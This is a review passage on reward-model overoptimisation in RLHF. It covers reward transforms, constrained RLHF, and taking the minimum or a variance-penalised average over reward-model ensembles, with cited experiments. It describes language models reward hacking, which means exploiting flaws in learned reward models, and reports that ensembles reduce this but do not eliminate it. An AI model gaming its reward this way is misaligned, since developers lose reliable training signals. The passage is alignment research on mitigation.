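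Wang and colleagues found that transforming the rewards before adding them worked substantially better than adding them untransformed. The transform gives most weight to improving poor answers, which reduces the incentive to exploit a reward that is already high. This is good evidence that diminishing returns can help with learned values, but the experiments used only two such values, and the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts.

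In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue model with two automatic scores. They found that raising each score improved the dialogue only up to a point, then made it worse. Their method estimates this point for each score and adjusts the scores' weights during training to keep either from going past it. The best stopping points depended on how the two scores were correlated, so developers can't safely set each limit separately.

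This combines a weighted sum with something like the ceilings in a range constraint. It addresses a problem that a soft minimum doesn't, since a soft minimum always rewards an increase in any score. But it requires a reliable way to tell when the dialogue has become worse, which is the hard part for most human values.

The more recent tests by Li and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues also used only a few rewards, mainly for properties a program can check, such as correctness and length. The hard minimum did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a formula with good properties in theory may still work badly in training.

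### Taking the lowest of several reward models

Other researchers have trained several reward models on the *same* value and used the lowest score. This tests using a minimum when an AI is uncertain, which Armstrong argued against, rather than using a minimum over different things people care about.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine scores from a group, or *ensemble*, of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five reward models score an answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. The average is 4 and the lowest score is 0. The variance is also 4, so a penalty of half the variance gives 2. An answer that all five models score at 3 would lose to this one under the average but beat it under the other two rules.

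"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested two cautious rules for combining scores from several learned reward models. One rule takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge, so the experiments could measure how far the learned scores drifted from those treated as true. The experiments also introduced errors into the training data by flipping 25% of the preference labels. When the system generated many answers and picked the highest-scoring one, the two rules almost eliminated the damage from over-optimisation and improved results by up to 70%. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the rules always reduced the damage, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

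These experiments come closer than the gridworlds to testing unusual outcomes, because picking the best of many answers tends to select ones that were rare in the reward models' training data. But the judge was another model, which could make some of the same mistakes as the reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same error. Ensembles worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Training several copies of one model on the same preferences therefore takes little compute but is a weak safeguard.
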